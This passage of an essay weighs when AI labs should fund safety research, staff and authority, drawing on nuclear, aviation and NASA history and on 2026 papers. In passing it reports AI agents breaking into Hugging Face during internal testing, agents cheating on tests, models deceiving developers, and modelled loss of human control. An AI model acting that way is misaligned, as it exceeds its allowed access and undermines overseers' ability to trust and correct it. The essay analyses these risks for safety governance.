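That threat could also encourage companies to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new document a "watered-down" version of its Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI says in the framework that it will work with outside evaluators when a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available, but in the new document it says only that it "may" seek outside advice. The new document applies mostly to models OpenAI has released, although the Hugging Face break-in involved models it was still testing.

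OpenAI says that the new document covers the legal minimum and that it will keep using the older framework where its own practices go further. This is a reasonable way to organize the paperwork, but it means the company can break its stronger promises with less legal risk. That is a form of the symbolic compliance that sociologists found in workplace law.

Audits could reduce the problem by checking what a company does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine safety decisions and AI systems used inside the company, as well as released products. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second relies more on private information and less on the company's own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a frontier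 lab. An auditor with access to internal records could at least compare the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations with what OpenAI's leaders decided.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the power of OpenAI's board committee to halt releases. They had leverage because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure, not because of an AI law. The Atomic Energy Commission had used similar leverage when it withheld uranium from a college reactor.

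## When should an AI lab invest in safety, judging by these cases?

The cases suggest that three safety investments should start at different times. A lab should begin safety research as soon as it has something useful to study. It should hire a safety team at least one lead time before its systems can harm outsiders. It should give that team authority before the company depends on income from releases the team might have to stop. The argument for early authority is the strongest, because the power to stop work also helps against hazards that nobody predicted.

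### Research, staff and authority

An organization can have any one of these without the others. OpenAI had safety researchers in 2017 but announced a team to check new models for catastrophic dangers only in 2023. The atomic bomb project's Health Division had staff before the first reactor ran but had no control over the experiments that later killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin.

The time and money required also differ. Research can take years and produce nothing useful. A team needs salaries every year and time to learn the company's systems. Authority costs almost nothing to write down but becomes expensive when somebody uses it and delays a release.

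A lab should plan to have a working safety team before it first tests any system that could affect people outside the company, rather than waiting until its first product release. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian when Uber had no commercial driverless service, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Early investment runs into a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

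Genus and Stirling (2018) write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answers to it. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can cheaply reverse, keep several technical options open, and choose many small units over a few huge ones. If nobody knows what a mistake would cost to fix, he advised picking the option with low fixed costs. Competition makes this advice harder to follow, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design and stop exploring others.

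AI labs can apply the same reasoning to how they release a model. A lab should do more safety work before publishing a model's weights than before running a small trial on its own servers, because it can end the trial but cannot recall copies of the weights.

The dilemma is also milder in some fields than in others. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews about four decades of experience and identifies three situations in which societies have managed risks fairly well:

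- **The technology is new but the harm is familiar.** Regulators can predict what a new factory's smoke will do because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements".
- **Operators build in many layers of protection.** Airlines and nuclear plants do this without knowing exactly how the next accident would happen.
- **The danger comes from research itself.** Scientists and their funders can then pause the work, as they did with recombinant DNA. A few experts also feared that new particle colliders might destroy the Earth, and physicists assessed that risk before running them.

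The feared disasters did not follow in the DNA and collider cases, but Parson accepts that this might have been luck.

AI fits these situations only partly. Hacking and fraud are familiar harms, so a lab can hire security experts before it has a model that can hack. A model that deceives its developers is a less familiar hazard. A few companies control the largest training runs, much as a few laboratories controlled the colliders, but the companies fund the runs themselves, so no public funder can attach conditions. Parson, who wrote years before ChatGPT, put AI among the hardest cases. The term covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" may miss dangerous uses and restrict harmless ones.

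### Why start early?

The most practical reason to invest early is that safety work takes time. The Chicago health physicists needed more than a year to turn existing photographic film into a reliable radiation badge. Uber expected its safety management system to take until 2024, about six years after the fatal crash. Money can speed up some of this work, but new staff still have to learn which warnings matter and whom to call.

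Some decisions are also hard to undo by the time a model is ready for release. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers often start writing a safety case at the beginning of development and update it until the system is retired. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) find that most proposed safety cases for frontier AI instead justify a finished model just before deployment. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its designers made throughout development, and that a series of test flights without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe.

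The comparable choices in AI include what data to train on and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety team that joins at the final tests can ask for extra filters, but changing the design may mean repeating much of the training. Feakins and colleagues warn that a late safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company has already decided.

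The third reason to invest early is bargaining power. A young lab gives up little by promising to delay dangerous models, because it has few customers waiting. Later, investors, customers and employees depend on the next release. The quarantine agencies similarly gave up much of their power over the Moon landings in their 1967 agreement with NASA.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety arrangements are more robust if organizations build them before competition peaks rather than after a failure. That is plausible, but all three of the paper's historical cases ended in disaster. Without a comparison with organizations that built their arrangements early, the paper cannot show how much the timing mattered.

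Software companies provide a more direct example of committing in advance. Many large online services have reliability engineers who use an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, the budget for a 30-day month is

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes

Once failures have used up those 43 minutes, the company can hold back new features until the service recovers. Managers can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately awkward and requires a written review. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the method works because leaders agree to the limit beforehand, so engineers do not have to argue for every delay.

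An AI lab could similarly agree to postpone its next release after a certain number of serious monitoring failures. A company loses its own customers when it has outages, so it has a selfish reason to keep such a promise. But if most of the harm from a lab's failures would fall on other people, the lab may need a law or an outside body to hold it to the limit.

### Why wait?

An early team may prepare for the wrong danger. The Los Alamos health physicists were not ready for sudden bursts of radiation, and NASA's quarantine committee guarded against microbes that did not exist. A lab that hires specialists in one hazard may turn out to need specialists in another.

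Some safety research also requires a capable model. Researchers could study learning from human preferences with simple systems in 2017, but they could not have studied how a large team of agents cheats on a test before such agents existed. Better models also help with the research itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's argument that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with those of a few years earlier.

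Gan, an economist, weighs this benefit against the hazards left unaddressed in the meantime. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second and 4 percent in the third, or about 7 percent in all. One research project would halve the risk in every later year.

- If the lab does the project at the start, the total falls to 3.5 percent.
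- If it waits a year, the total is 1 + (2 + 4)/2 = 4 percent, so waiting is worse.
- If a year of better models doubles the project's power, so that it halves later risks twice, the total is 1 + (2 + 4)/4 = 2.5 percent. Waiting is now better.
- If the lab waits another year and the power doubles again, to four halvings, the total is 1 + 2 + 4/16 = 3.25 percent. It has waited too long.

The best date to invest depends on how fast safety research becomes more productive, and Gan points out that nobody has measured its productivity in terms of risk. A real lab can avoid part of the problem by starting with work that does not need a stronger model and continuing as its models improve.

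Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), favors investing early unless productivity rises quickly, because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining danger. The paper models an 18-month period of very rapid AI progress in which a lab moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the beginning. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received. The chance of an irreversible loss of human control falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. These inputs are forecasters' judgments, so the results support the direction of the argument but are weak evidence of the true size of the risk.

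A lab that slows down still needs to invest in safety research. In a related model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a month of delay is valuable because safety knowledge grows during that month. If researchers learn nothing, a slower lab only spends longer exposed to the risks of its existing models.

An early safety team can also make a company less careful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of competition between AI developers in which spending on safety can increase total risk because it encourages them to deploy immature systems sooner. A team may also exist mainly to reassure people, which *Unsafe at any AUC* calls the problem of the "official dissident". In experiments on group decisions, appointing a devil's advocate did little if colleagues knew the person was only playing a part. A critic without independence,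 information or influence can make a decision look well examined without improving it.

These are good reasons to keep an early team small and let it change its priorities, but weaker reasons to withhold authority from it. Even if a forecast about lunar microbes was wrong, the power to postpone a launch would have been just as useful against a faulty hatch. Early rules can also be temporary, like the recombinant DNA guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health relaxed as evidence accumulated.

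### A simple model of founding early

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a safety function needs 12 months to become effective and a lab releases a model every two months. If the lab founds the function on the day of an incident, it will miss

12 ÷ 2 = 6 releases

With a head start of eight months, it would miss only (12 − 8) ÷ 2 = 2 models. A lab that released one model a year would miss only one, even without a head start.

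A long enough pause also gives an organization time to set up a safety function. After the Apollo fire, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months, so a safety office with a 12-month lead time could have been ready for the next crewed flight. The training delays that AI labs announced in 2026 lasted weeks, which is too short to set up an office with that lead time.

Founding the function early pays if

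probability of the hazard × harm averted > cost

Suppose each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident, and an incident would do $1 billion of harm. Suppose also that an effective safety function would prevent half of that harm, and that founding it a year earlier costs an extra $20 million. The chance of at least one incident in six releases is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent. The expected harm averted is 0.059 × $500 million, or about $29 million, which exceeds the extra cost, so the lab should act early.

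The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected harm averted | Extra cost | Does founding early pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $29 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Releases come every six months | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| Each release has a 0.5 percent chance of an incident | $15 million | $20 million | No |
| Staff can only advise, and prevent a fifth of the harm | $12 million | $20 million | No |
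| An incident does $10 billion of harm | $293 million | $20 million | Yes |
| The function also causes a delay that costs $15 million | $29 million | $35 million | No |
| Managers feel reassured, and the chance rises to 1.5 percent per release | $15 million | $20 million | No |
| The lab pays for only a tenth of the harm | $3 million to the lab | $20 million | Not for the lab |

Faster releases strengthen the case for acting early, because more of them go out during the lead time. The case is weaker when the safety team lacks authority, because a team that managers can ignore costs as much as one they must obey. The last row shows why a lab may wait even when society would be better off if it acted early. Insurance and shared liability narrowed the gap between society's interests and those of boiler and reactor owners.

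In the original example, an early safety team is worth its cost only if the chance of an incident is above about 0.7 percent per release, but no lab can reliably tell 0.5 percent from 1 percent for a new kind of model. If a catastrophe could kill millions of people, even a very small probability can justify the cost. The case for an early team then depends on whether it would prevent any of that harm.

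### Lessons from older disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs could drift toward failure even if everyone follows the safety procedures. They identify four mechanisms behind the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA:

- **Production pressure.** Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.
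- **False assurance from success.** Each Shuttle that landed safely made it easier to approve the next flight.
- **Structural secrecy.** The ordinary division of work keeps warnings from people who could act on them. Operators at Three Mile Island had handled small faults with improvised fixes, without systematically reporting them. When a relief valve stuck open, contradictory instruments kept them from understanding what was happening inside the reactor.
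- **Weakening oversight.** Boeing employees carried out much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on the regulator's behalf. The software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor.

The paper finds signs of all four in AI. Labs compete intensely, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and write and enforce most of their own rules. Several safety researchers have resigned because they thought their employers put products first.

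Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the same facts could describe organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at what prompts a lab to change its safety policies. A lab that is learning would change them when it discovers something about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen them when competition increases. Both patterns appeared in 2026. Anthropic dropped a promise in February because its competitors might not stop, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

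*Unsafe at any AUC* covers a wider range of disasters and draws six lessons that it says the AI industry has not learned:

1. Organizations underestimate risk, often because knowledge of it is scattered among different teams.
2. Rewards for growth and speed outweigh rewards for caution.
3. Companies in a permanent rush take the time they need from safety work.
4. Employees hide bad news, or managers explain it away. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could cause large losses, and the risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
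5. Parts that work correctly can still combine into a dangerous system.
6. Designers leave the hardest decisions to operators and then blame them for accidents.

A safety team can look for scattered risks and dangerous combinations of parts before a lab has a product. The team has less control over rewards and deadlines, which senior managers set. A lab that founds a team early but keeps paying its executives mainly for growth has dealt with only some of these problems.

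The paper also argues that AI is not too unusual for established safety methods, since large software systems have always behaved in surprising ways and companies still learned to run them reliably. This supports borrowing methods such as incident reviews and rehearsals for failure. The paper gives less guidance on when to invest in safety, because most of these disasters happened at organizations whose technology had been in use for years.

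### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many critics of the comparison stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that history can still provide useful concepts and warnings about what fails, even if nobody can copy an old institution directly.

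One of those warnings is against postponing AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord based it on his study of how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He argued that the key ideas would leak even with wartime secrecy, so rivals would be close behind and the leading lab would have little time left for safety.

The speed of AI development makes old timetables hard to reuse. The Minuteman reviewers wanted most safety studies to begin about three years before the missile entered service. A lab that releases a model every two months would release 18 in that time, and it can hardly know at the start what the last of them will do. Such a lab probably needs to rely less on studies scheduled for a particular product and more on a permanent team that follows every training run.

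A safety team's job is harder to define at an AI lab because the lab's models are general-purpose. The Navy could limit SUBSAFE to flooding, but an AI lab has to consider hackers, biologists, lonely teenagers and its own automated agents, all using the same model. A team with broad authority and a changing group of specialists therefore suits a lab better than one with a permanent list of hazards.

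AI also has few serious accidents on record. The US Air Force could study thousands of crashes, many in similar aircraft, while AI labs have a handful of well-documented incidents, and each new model may fail in ways the last one did not. Labs also have less physical evidence to examine. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd answer is a warning or ordinary behavior. Collecting enough accidents to calculate reliable rates could take several generations of models. Labs can learn sooner from near misses, and one proposal in Hatz's review is that developers decide in advance which events they must report.

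The biggest difference between AI and cases such as nuclear reactors is that AI now does much of the research that produces better AI. Automated research can also help safety teams, which strengthens the case for leaving some problems to better models, but it could leave those teams much less time.

The scenario in Gan's models shows how little time a lab could have to found a safety function. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that AI would need about 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost all intellectual work. In the scenario, progress is slow at first and then accelerates, so about 70 percent of the gain in ability comes in the last six months. A safety function that takes 12 months to become effective would be ready for those six months if the lab founded it on the first day. If the lab waited six months, the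 function would become effective just as the 18 months ended.
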